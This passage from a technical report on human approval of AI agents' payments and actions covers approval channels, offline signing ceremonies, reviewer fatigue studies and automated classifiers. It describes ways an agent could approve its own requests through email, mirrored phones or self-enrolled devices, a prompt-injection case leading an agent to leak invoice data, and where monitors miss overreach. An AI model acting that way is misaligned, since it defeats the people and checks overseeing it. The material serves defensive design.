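If nobody answers before the deadline, the payment service should withhold the payment for now. CIBA uses different errors for an expired request and an explicit refusal, and the company should keep that distinction. The agent may ask once more at a sensible hour if the request expired, but a person should decide whether it may ask again after a refusal.

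The right deadline depends on the action. Fernandez and colleagues use two minutes in an example, and NIST's limit for an out-of-band login is ten minutes. Both suit someone waiting at a screen, but a finance director on a flight would miss either one. For an invoice, four hours or a working day is more realistic. The longer the deadline, the more important it is to recheck the payment's conditions.

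Neither IBM nor Auth0 reports how long approvers take to answer. A company can measure this in a trial by logging when each request reaches the phone and when the decision comes back. It can then choose a deadline that, for example, 95% of genuine requests meet. It can also use the log to estimate how many requests will be pending at any time. If an agent sends six requests in an eight-hour day and the director takes two hours on average to answer, about 6 ÷ 8 × 2 = 1.5 will be pending.

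A deputy shortens the wait but gives an attacker another target. If the director and the deputy each independently have a 90% chance of answering in time, at least one answers 99% of the time. If an attacker has a 2% chance of controlling each person's phone, the chance of controlling at least one rises to almost 4%. A deputy also helps if the director loses her phone, since she can't approve anything until the company enrolls a new one. Before enrolling it, the company should verify her identity in person or with a spare security key, because an attacker may impersonate her and report her phone lost.

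### Channels that are separate in name only

An approval channel gives no protection if the agent can approve requests on it. For example, an assistant that manages the director's email can open an approval link sent to her inbox. Auth0 lists email as one way to notify a user. This is safe if the email only tells her to open a separate app, but not if clicking a link in it counts as approval.

Many laptops can also display text messages from a paired phone, and some can show and control the phone's whole screen. An agent that operates the director's laptop might therefore be able to read a code sent to her phone or tap "approve" on the phone's screen from the laptop.

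| Approval method | How the agent might answer | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Link in an email | Reads her mail and opens the link | Approval only in a separate app |
| Code by text message | Reads messages copied to her laptop | No codes by text message |
| Push notice | Controls the phone through screen mirroring | A fingerprint or PIN for each approval, with mirroring off |
| Approval web page | Uses the browser in which she has logged in | A fresh passkey check for each payment |
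| Any app or key | Enrolls a device of its own with administrator access | No access for the agent to the login system |

A PIN helps only if the agent can't learn it. If the director types it on a laptop that the agent can monitor, the agent may be able to enter it later. A fingerprint sensor or a button on a security key requires a physical act, so either is a better last step for a large payment.

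NIST allows both channels to end on the same device, provided the device doesn't pass information from one to the other without the user's participation. An ordinary phone app may meet that condition. A laptop or phone doesn't meet it if an agent can read the screen and press buttons, even if the channels use separate apps.

The company can check this before it connects the agent to real money. It can list every device, mailbox and account that could approve a payment, including those used to recover a lost login, and find out which the agent can reach. It can then submit a $1 test payment, tell the agent to approve it by any means available, and close any route the agent finds.

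## Air-gapped signing: keeping the key or the agent off the network

An agent may later gain access to an approval channel that it can't reach today. An air gap is a more drastic form of separation, in which a system has no network connection to the outside.

Air-gapping can mean disconnecting either the machine that holds the signing key or the agent itself. If only the key is offline, the agent can still request a $500,000 payment, but the payment can't go through until someone carries the request to the offline machine and brings back a signature. If the agent is offline, it can't take any action that requires the network, such as contacting the bank.

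### An offline signature, step by step

Suppose the finance director's key is on a laptop that has no network hardware and stays in a locked room.

1. The agent submits the supplier payment. The enforcement point writes the payment record m, including the one-time number and the expiry, and prints it as a QR code, a square pattern that a camera can read. It could also save m to a USB drive.
2. The director takes the printout to the locked room and holds it up to the laptop's camera.
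3. The laptop decodes m, rejects unknown or missing fields, and displays the payee, account and amount.
4. She compares them with a paper copy of the supplier's contract.
5. She enters a PIN, and the laptop signs the action digest.
6. The laptop displays the signature as a second QR code. She photographs it with her phone, which sends it to the enforcement point.
7. The enforcement point makes its usual checks and pays.

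The phone in step 6 can be an ordinary one, because the signature is not secret and fits only this payment.

Decoding the record offline matters as much as keeping the key offline. If the laptop received only the digest, the director would have to trust an online screen for the details, as the signers of what Bybit called its cold wallet did. The air gap would still protect the key from theft, but the director could be tricked into using it to sign something they didn't intend to approve.

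Because it is offline, the laptop also can't check whether someone has already paid the invoice, and its list of approved accounts is only as recent as the last copy someone carried in. Its clock drifts, so the enforcement point has to check the expiry. The expiry must allow time for the walk to the locked room, so a five-minute limit is too short.

### What can cross the gap

Every request is also a way in for an attacker, and every signature is a way out.

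| Crossing | What it can bring in | What it can take out |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by hand | A few characters, with mistakes | A few characters |
| QR code | Up to about 3 kilobytes: a deceptive request, or data that exploits a fault in the decoder | The signature, and anything hidden in it |
| Write-once disc | Hundreds of megabytes of files, including programs | Nothing, if the machine can't write discs |
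| USB drive | Gigabytes of files, and a device that may pretend to be a keyboard | Anything the machine can read, including a key stored as a file |
| Software update | A complete replacement of the signing program | Nothing by itself |

A QR code is safer than a USB drive mainly because it holds so little data. Another program can also check that the code contains only the expected fields. Neither the small capacity nor the check prevents a well-formed request to pay a fraudster.

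Updates are rare, but a malicious one can change what the laptop displays and signs. Before installing an update, the company should compare its hash with one obtained through a separate route.

### One-way links

A data diode is a device that lets data pass in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and only a light sensor at the other, so no software fault or stolen password can make data flow backward. This guarantee applies only to that link and does not ensure that the data is safe.

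If the diode points toward the signing machine, requests can arrive continuously without anyone carrying them. Malware can arrive too, although it can't send the key back through the same diode. A second diode pointing outward would let the signature leave, but the two together form a two-way connection, so malware that entered through the first could send the key out through the second. A simple checker on the outbound path, which passes only signatures that verify, limits what malware can send.

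A data diode that points outward suits records better than requests, because data can only leave the signing machine. The machine can send its log to an auditor, and nobody can use that link to break in. The auditor's machine can't request a missing entry, so the signing machine has to number the entries and send each one more than once.

### The DNSSEC root key ceremony

The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses, depends on an offline key that people have used on a published schedule since 2010. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS so that a computer can detect a forged answer. The chain of signatures starts with this key, which belongs to the root zone, the top level of DNS.

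ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, manages this root key through its IANA function and keeps it in HSMs at two sites, in Virginia and California. The root key signs only other keys. Verisign, a company that runs parts of the DNS, uses one of those keys to sign the rest of the root zone whenever the zone changes, and replaces that key every three months.

CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), written by a Verisign engineer, describes how the root key signs.

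1. A month or two ahead, Verisign prepares a file with the public keys for the coming quarter and sends it to IANA.
2. At the ceremony, participants take the HSM, a laptop and the activation cards out of safes. The laptop starts from a read-only disc.
3. Card holders activate the HSM, and a USB drive brings in Verisign's file.
4. The laptop checks the file and displays the keys, their dates and the file's hash, written as 32 ordinary words.
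5. A Verisign employee, who has shown identification and proof of employment, reads out the words from Verisign's own record. Everyone else compares them with the screen.
6. The HSM signs, and the USB drive carries the result out. IANA usually sends it to Verisign the next day, and Verisign verifies it again.

Reading out all 32 words stops people from comparing only the ends of a long hash. This check would expose a file that someone had swapped on the way to the ceremony, but not a bad key that an intruder had placed in the file at Verisign, because the words would then match.

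### Who has to be in the room

Each site has seven outside card holders. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of them to be present to activate an HSM and to stay while it is active. They must come from separate organizations and have no affiliation with ICANN, Verisign or the ICANN affiliate that operates the key. The policy publishes the PIN for every card, 11223344, so the protection depends on who holds the cards and who can enter the room.

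Each card stays in a deposit box that needs two keys, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022). The card holder has one key, and the staff member who runs the ceremony has the other. That staff member can't enter the ceremony room without a witness. ICANN and Verisign employees and outside auditors also attend, and IANA publishes the script, logs and camera footage.

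A separate group of seven volunteers holds shares of the key that protects the backups, and any five of them can restore it. Each has to prove once a year that they still have their share. This yearly check is a useful precaution for a company too, since a lost share would otherwise go unnoticed until someone needed it.

IANA (2026) reports that auditors have found no exceptions in their reviews of the DNS root key for sixteen consecutive years. Minor departures from the ceremony script are still common. A card holder wrote in LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* that the April 2025 ceremony was the first without one in his two years in the role.

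### The cost of one authorization

IANA scheduled the ceremony of 12 November 2026 to start at 18:00 UTC and last four and a half hours. The file names listed in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) place the four signing runs between 19:25 and 19:39, so almost an hour and a half of preparation came first.

Filip (2023), in *Root Zone KSK ceremony*, reports that one earlier ceremony took 14 people six hours (84 person-hours) and another took 19 people three and a half hours (66.5 person-hours). Both included other work, such as replacing card holders, so these figures overstate the time needed for signing alone. They also leave out travel and preparation.

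A normal signing run covers nine sets of keys, each for about ten days, which works out to 7.4 to 9.3 person-hours per authorization. At an illustrative $100 an hour, each authorization costs $740 to $930, compared with 3.6 cents per action signed by the rented HSMs in the earlier example.

Signing more sets of keys in one ceremony reduces the labor per set. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that a single ceremony in April 2020, during the pandemic, covered nine months instead of the usual three. If signing 27 sets of keys took the same 66.5 to 84 person-hours, each set would require about 2.5 to 3.1 person-hours.

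Key sets are repetitive, and software can check most of their contents. An agent's actions vary more, so people have to read each one. If a ceremony takes F person-hours to set up and each action takes v person-hours to review, a batch of n actions takes F/n + v person-hours per action. For example, if three people spend two hours on setup and then five minutes each on every action, F is 6 and v is 0.25.

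| Actions in the batch | Person-hours per action | Length of the ceremony |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| 10 | 0.85 | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 100 | 0.31 | 10 hours 20 minutes |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | About 169 hours |

Batching spreads the setup over more actions but doesn't shorten the time needed to read each one. A batch of ten is practical, but a batch of 2,000, one day's work for a busy agent, would occupy three people around the clock for a week.

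The actions also have to wait for the batch. A request that arrives at a random time waits three and a half days on average if the ceremony is weekly, and about six weeks if it is quarterly.

Signing early also gives circumstances more time to change. IANA's policy limits each root signature to 21 days of validity and normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. In an emergency, IANA may sign further ahead, but it must withhold the extra signatures until they fall within the 180 days. A company that signs a month of database changes in one session needs similar validity dates on each approval and a safe place to store unused approvals.

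### Changing the root key in 2026

On 11 October 2026 a new root key, KSK-2024, began signing. It was only the second replacement since 2010, after one in 2018. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, ICANN announced four days after the 2026 switch that it had gone as planned. ICANN was still evaluating reports that the switch had affected some systems. The old key is due for revocation on 11 January 2027.

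Replacing the key took almost two and a half years. IANA generated the new key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, had to see it for 30 days before they trusted it automatically. According to ICANN, more than 95% of the resolvers that report such data came to trust it. ICANN had originally planned to replace the key every three years, but the pandemic delayed that plan. IANA made a successor in 2023, but then had to generate another because of new HSMs.

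Getting the rest of the world to accept the new key took the longest. A company with one enforcement point can replace an offline key in an afternoon, but a company whose customers' devices store its public key has to get all those devices to accept the new one, as ICANN did on a larger scale. Such a company should publish its next key well before the key is needed.

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists four signing runs in August for the quarter of the switch to the new key. One was for going ahead, and three were for postponing or reversing the change. If the new key had caused widespread failures in October, the operators would already have had the signatures needed to go back.

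A company can do the same with a risky database change by signing the reversal in the same session. But each unused alternative is still a valid approval, so the company must guard it and destroy it once the danger has passed.

BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* argues that publishing, activating, revoking and destroying a key are separate decisions, with different evidence and different options for reversal. Activating a new key is reversible while the old key still exists, but destroying a key is not. A company migrating a database should therefore ask for a fresh signature before an agent deletes the old one, even if people approved the whole migration weeks earlier.

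### Malware on removable media

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, reached control systems that had no internet connection at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It could spread on USB drives, and it ran on vulnerable Windows computers as soon as someone viewed the drive's contents. It changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges while the operators' screens displayed normal readings.

An infected signing laptop could also display the genuine supplier's account while signing a payment to a different one. A second offline machine with separately maintained software could decode the record again and check the signature against it before anyone carries the signature out.

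Because the disc in the root ceremony is read-only, malware that arrived on the USB drive might affect that session, but it couldn't save itself to the disc and remain there for the next one. IANA also publishes the laptop's operating system and its hash, so outsiders can examine the software. A company can copy both measures cheaply.

### Leaks without a network

Malware on a disconnected computer can also send data to a nearby receiver by varying the machine's heat, sound or radio emissions. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University have measured many of these covert channels. The last column gives the time needed to send a 256-bit private key at the reported rate, without error correction.

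| Channel | Reported rate | Reported range | Time for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, between neighboring computers | 8 bits an hour | 40 centimeters | 32 hours |
| Fan noise | Up to 900 bits an hour | 8 meters | 17 minutes |
| Radio emissions from memory chips | Up to 1,000 bits a second | A few meters | About a quarter of a second |

These rates are far too low to steal a customer database but high enough to steal a key. All the experiments assume that the attacker has already infected the offline machine and has a receiver close by, so they are not evidence that an attacker can get into a clean machine from outside.

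An attacker who has infected the laptop may not need any of these channels. Malicious software can choose nonces that hide pieces of the key in signatures that verify normally, so the director would leak the key gradually as she carries signatures out. A company gains more from tightening control over what goes into the laptop than from shielding the room against radio signals, unless it expects a well-funded attacker with access to the building.

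### Disconnecting the agent

A disconnected agent can do useful work on material that people bring to it. For example, a company could put a copy of its customer records on an isolated server and have the agent find duplicates. The agent might ruin the copy, but it couldn't email the records to anyone or pay an invoice, and nobody would have to approve each step.

The agent's language model has to run inside the isolated environment too, which excludes models available only over the internet. The agent also loses web search, live prices and most of the tools that make it useful for paying suppliers.

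An air-gapped agent can still cause harm through the results people carry out. If the agent writes a script that merges duplicate records and an employee runs it on the live database, the script has the employee's access and the air gap doesn't protect the database. The company should treat the script as a new request and have someone review it before it runs. A list of 200 proposed merges is easier to check than a program, so the company can ask the agent for a list and apply it with its own software.

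In tests during 2026, some environments that operators believed were isolated had outside connections. A company therefore has to verify isolation by trying to reach outside systems from inside the environment, before the agent starts and after every change to the setup.

### Actions worth a ceremony

Offline signing suits keys that the company uses a few times a year and whose misuse would undo every other protection. The best candidate is probably a root key that signs the enforcement point's list of approvers, which changes only when someone joins, leaves or loses a device. Recovery keys are also good candidates because the company needs them only after losing too many approvers' keys. Offline signing also suits rare changes that nobody can reverse, such as destroying the last backup of a closed business.

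Air-gapped signing is a poor fit for the $500,000 supplier payment if the company makes several like it every week. People who have to visit a locked room six times a day will soon ask for a copy of the key on a connected computer, which would defeat the air gap.

Emergencies need a faster process. IANA's policy calls for the ability to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) refers to procedures for restoring essential operations, including signing, within 48 hours. Even 48 hours is too long when a thief has an approver's security key, so the company can let an online administrator remove an approver immediately but require the offline key to add one. An attacker who took over the administrator's account could then block payments by removing every approver but couldn't approve a payment.

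## How many approvals people can give with care

A large signing ceremony is slow mainly because people have to read every action. The same limit applies to every mechanism that includes a person, because signing software can handle far more actions than anyone can read.

### The arithmetic for 10,000 actions a day

Suppose a company runs five agents that each propose 2,000 actions a day. The two-module HSM cluster described earlier could sign all 10,000 in about 3.3 seconds. At 160 milliseconds per signature, FROST signers in separate data centers would need about 27 minutes.

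Reviewing 10,000 actions a day at 30 seconds each takes about 83 person-hours, which is full-time work for 14 people if each does six hours of concentrated reading a day. Requiring two people to approve each action doubles the total to about 167 person-hours, whether they use security keys, key shares or phones.

Suppose the company sends only 1% of its 10,000 actions to people, and two reviewers each spend three minutes on every action they receive. That takes 100 × 2 × 3 = 600 minutes, or 10 person-hours. Each reviewed action gets six minutes of attention instead of 30 seconds. But nobody looks at the other 9,900, so the method of choosing the 1% matters as much as the reviews do.

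### Why waiting times rise steeply

Ten person-hours sounds manageable for two reviewers, at five hours each. How long a request waits depends on how much spare time they have.

In the simplest queue model, requests reach one reviewer at random times and reviews vary in length. If a review takes S minutes on average and the reviewer is busy for a fraction ρ of the day, the average time from request to decision is S / (1 − ρ). The table uses three-minute reviews and an eight-hour day.

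| Requests a day | Share of the day spent reviewing | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 62.5% | 8 minutes |
| 128 | 80% | 15 minutes |
| 144 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 152 | 95% | 1 hour |
| 160 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 100 requests to 152 increases the work by about half but makes the wait more than seven times as long. A reviewer who is busy half the time can clear a burst of requests in the next quiet spell. A reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has hardly any quiet spells, so each burst adds to a backlog that is still there when the next one arrives. These figures are long-run averages, and a reviewer who starts every morning with an empty queue would have shorter waits. Agents can also lengthen the wait by submitting requests in batches. If 40 requests arrive together at nine o'clock, the reviewer won't decide the last one until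 eleven.

A reviewer can almost eliminate the queue by reading each request less carefully. At 152 requests a day, cutting each review from three minutes to 90 seconds lowers the average time to a decision from an hour to about three minutes. People waiting for approvals will notice the shorter wait, but the drop in care will probably go unnoticed until a harmful action gets through.

### How often people approve

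Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

Many users also turn off the prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Some of the rise may be because people who use an agent that heavily were more willing to trust it from the start.

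Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That can work for code, because a developer can restore an earlier version, but not for a $500,000 payment, because the money has gone by the time anyone interrupts.

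A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. People do push back when a question seems worth their time. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work, although many of those rejections are probably about the approach and not about danger.

Many developers say they approve agent actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most of the code their agents wrote. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or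 privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among the others. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. The sample was not representative, and people may misjudge their own habits.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115 people, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Software that uses past approvals to learn which prompts to skip could therefore be relying on approvals people gave without thinking.

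### Experiments with dangerous requests

Testing how well people review requests requires including some they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers who believed they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

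Anthropic ran the study itself, and the results support a product change it was making. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so losing a file would not have harmed them. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline.

Two academic experiments found better but still worrying results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The group that had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time, or 32% without the mildest one, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some participants may have approved the extra actions because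 they wanted them. The group spent 142 seconds on the 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the content of the approval prompt matters. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look right. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, and half of the requests were harmful.

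| Experiment and what people saw | How common bad requests were | Bad requests approved | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | One per session | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Yan, a description of every action | 7 of 18 | 40.3% | About 8 s on average |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 55.0% | 16.3 s (median) |
| The same, with exact details of the action | 6 of 12 | 43.3% | 23.4 s |
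| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 6 of 12 | 32.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 6 of 12 | 24.2% | 33.2 s |

More information helped the volunteers, but it took time. At 33.2 seconds each, 10,000 decisions would take 92 person-hours. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

The bad requests differed in kind as well as number, so the table can't show that their rarity caused the poor result in Anthropic's study, though older research makes this plausible.

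### Habituation and rare targets

Habituation means responding less to something because it keeps appearing. In computer security, the evidence for it comes mostly from warnings and phone permissions. In a 2012 study of Android phones, only 17% of participants paid attention to the permission screen when they installed an app. In a three-week experiment that Anthony Vance and colleagues published in 2018, phone users heeded permission warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

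People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, because they stop searching sooner. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Both experiments predate AI agents, and examining a cluttered picture is different from reviewing a payment request. But an approver who sees one fraudulent invoice in 1,000 faces both difficulties at once.

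### One bad action in 1,000

Suppose 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, and a reviewer catches 70% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 2% of the harmless ones. Over 10,000 reviews, the expected results are as follows.

| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmless | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | 207 | 9,793 | 10,000 |

Only 7 of the 207 refusals, about 3%, are correct. The reviewer is doing well, yet colleagues will find that almost every refusal held up legitimate work. If sorting out a false alarm takes ten minutes, the 200 false alarms add 33 person-hours to the 83 spent reviewing. The reviewer is then under pressure to refuse less often, which saves the company time every day but lets more harmful actions through.

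The 70% is also generous. At the 13.6% that Anthropic measured, the same reviewer would catch one or two of the ten.

### Asking less often

The obvious remedy is to ask approvers fewer, better-chosen questions. An approver could review one plan instead of 40 separate commands, or review only payments to new accounts.

A simulation by Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, illustrates why asking a reviewer about every action can be worse than asking about fewer. Turan assumed that the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. An automated guard decided which of 125 actions to send to this reviewer. When it sent all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent 64% of them, 42% of the dangerous actions got through. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from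 the assumed fatigue, and nobody has measured how reliability declines in people who review agents' actions. An attacker could exploit such a decline by burying one harmful request among many harmless ones, a variation on sending repeated prompts.

One objection to asking for fewer approvals is that no person reviews the actions left out, and it is hard to choose which to leave out. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. Another objection is that people may not use the time they save to make better decisions. Yan tested a version in which a model screened the 18 actions first and sent ten to participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of eight, but they approved the seven 46.1% of the time, no better than people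 who had decided on all 18.

An approved plan must also list every account and amount, just as a batch approval should.

### Showing differences instead of full records

People can check a short list of changes faster than a full record. For the supplier payment, the screen might show that the account number differs from last month's and that the amount is 40% higher, with the unchanged fields below. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show only the changed lines, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. This association may not be causal, because careful people may be more inclined to look at diffs.

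*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

An approval screen that shows what has changed is reliable only if the record it compares against is correct. If an attacker changed the supplier's account in the company's files last week, this week's payment will match the files and the screen will show no change. The screen should therefore compare each payment with the last one the supplier confirmed receiving.

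Summaries of consequences have a similar weakness. Hossain and colleagues' display relies on a monitor that tracks which files an agent used to make other files. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For the rest, the reviewer would see an incomplete summary with no warning. The display's advantage over a plain log is also uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the display, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, the display and the log each led to 7 wrong approvals out of 30.

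### Planted test requests

A company can find out how carefully its approvers read by occasionally sending them a fake request that they should refuse. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into images of real bags. The enforcement point should hold no pending action that matches the fake, so that signing the fake can't release anything.

Planting one bad request in every 100 would also raise the share of bad requests that reviewers see from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90, which should help if the 2005 findings apply here.

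The tests take time to become informative. At one a day, a reviewer sees 20 in about four working weeks. If she catches 14, her estimated catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 85%. Reviewers may also learn to recognize fakes, especially if the same person writes them all. A more serious risk is that a reviewer refuses a real attack, assumes it was a test and tells nobody. The approval page should therefore show immediately after each decision whether the request was a test. If a reviewer refuses a suspicious request that was not a test, the refusal should start an investigation.

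### Minimum review times and review-time records

The approval page can keep its approve button inactive for, say, 30 seconds. This prevents a reflexive tap, but the approver can read email while waiting. Hossain and colleagues found that people decided faster with their consequence display than with the full log and made no more mistakes, which also suggests that time is not the main factor in careful approval. A fixed wait annoys people most on requests they already understand, which is a reason to reserve it for the largest actions.

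Recording review times, as Schrock proposes for quorums, is easier than enforcing a minimum. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 200-word record takes 50 seconds, so someone who approves it after four seconds can't have read it all, though taking 60 seconds doesn't prove that they did. Review times are most useful for spotting trends. If the median falls from 90 seconds in March to 15 in June, either the requests have become easier or the approvers have stopped reading, and the company can use planted requests to find out which.

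If approvers know that quick decisions count against them, they will leave requests open longer. A company that wants accurate records of review times should use them to adjust the number of requests, not to rank staff.

### Rotation

Limiting consecutive reviews addresses fatigue. If a company has 100 requests a day and each needs two reviewers, that makes 200 reviews. With a limit of 40 reviews per person per day, the company needs five people, each reviewing for two hours.

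If five people share the approvals, each sees fewer invoices from any one supplier and is less likely to notice an odd one. All five also need training, access and signing keys, and an attacker has more people to approach. Keeping reviewers rested would not solve the whole problem either, since Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

### Automated pre-screening

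Software can review every action without tiring. In August 2026 Anthropic made such a check, called auto mode, the default for Claude Code on most of its subscription plans. Simple rules allow some actions, and a classifier (here, a language model) allows or blocks the rest. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

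The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester experiment, including 800 that a person had approved. It missed only six that a person had caught. It performed worse on real incidents. In the evaluation Anthropic published when it introduced auto mode, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

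A company could use a classifier like this to choose what its approvers see. If 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, it would flag about 8.3 of them and 40 harmless ones. Two reviewers, each taking three minutes per action, could examine all 48 in under five person-hours, and about one request in six would be harmful instead of one in 1,000. If each reviewer independently catches 70% of the harmful actions they see and both must approve, the company stops about 7.6 of the ten. That is slightly more than one reviewer would stop by checking all 10,000, which would take 83 hours. If a single reviewer approves 46% of the flagged harmful actions, as Yan's participants did, the company stops about 4.5.

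Blocking every flagged action would stop all 8.3. Reviewers can only release actions the classifier has flagged, so review reduces the number of catches but lets legitimate work continue. A company might reasonably accept that tradeoff for a software change but not for a large payment, where a delay does little harm.

The main objection is that a second model may share the first one's errors. If two models each miss 17% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, about 3% of harmful actions get past both. If the second model misses half of what the first misses, 8.5% do. Anthropic's classifier is a Claude model that checks a Claude agent, so some overlap is likely. Anthropic tries to reduce it by withholding the agent's explanations and the content the agent has read, so that neither the agent's arguments nor hidden instructions can influence the classifier. In most of the misses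 Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, the classifier, or a person reading quickly, might take a user's request to "clean up" a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Results also depend heavily on the test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test on 128 deliberately ambiguous server-administration tasks, in which auto mode reportedly missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions were edits to files inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

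### Whether frequent prompts still help

Defenders of frequent prompts can point to how often people refuse. Yan's participants turned down about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw only a short description turned down 45% of the harmful actions. In 2013 field data on more than 25 million browser warnings, Firefox users clicked past only about a tenth of the warnings about malicious sites. A prompt also tells the user what the agent is doing, so a user who approves one step may still interrupt the agent later. Prompts also force attackers to make their requests look acceptable, which rules out the crudest attacks.

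The opposing view is that frequent prompts lead people to approve actions without reviewing them. In the same 2013 data, Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about website certificates, which often appeared on harmless sites. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 80 of its 290 reports to users who had approved everything automatically, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. Approving prompts unread may be worse than switching them off, because the company then has a valid signature and believes that someone checked.

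Both views fit the evidence, since the high refusal rates come from situations in which people had reason to expect trouble. Approvers at a busy company rarely have such a reason, so they are more like Anthropic's testers, who met one dangerous command among many routine ones while trying to finish other work. For high-consequence actions, there is therefore a stronger case for sending approvers only a few requests a day, with enough time and information to refuse each one. A company that wants to ask more often should first use planted requests to measure how many its own approvers catch.

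## Limits set in advance, and a design that combines the mechanisms

If approvers see only a few requests a day, software has to decide the rest. A standing limit is a rule that people approve in advance so that a defined class of actions can go ahead without further approval. For example, the finance director could sign one rule that lets the invoice agent pay 40 known suppliers up to $1,000 per payment. The enforcement point would then check every payment against that rule.

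### What the person signs

The signed rule is called a mandate. One for the invoice agent might contain these fields.

| Field | Example | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The invoice agent's public key | Stops other programs from using the mandate |
| Operation | Pay an unpaid invoice | Excludes refunds and changes of bank details |
| Payees | 40 account numbers | Stops payments to strangers |
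| Amounts | $1,000 a payment, $20,000 in any 24 hours | Limits the loss |
| Period | Until 31 December | Forces someone to review the rule |
| Revocation | Where to find the list of cancelled mandates | Lets the company stop the agent early |

The agent signs each request with its own key. The enforcement point verifies both signatures, checks that nobody has cancelled the mandate, tests the payment against every field, and adds the amount to a running total before it pays.

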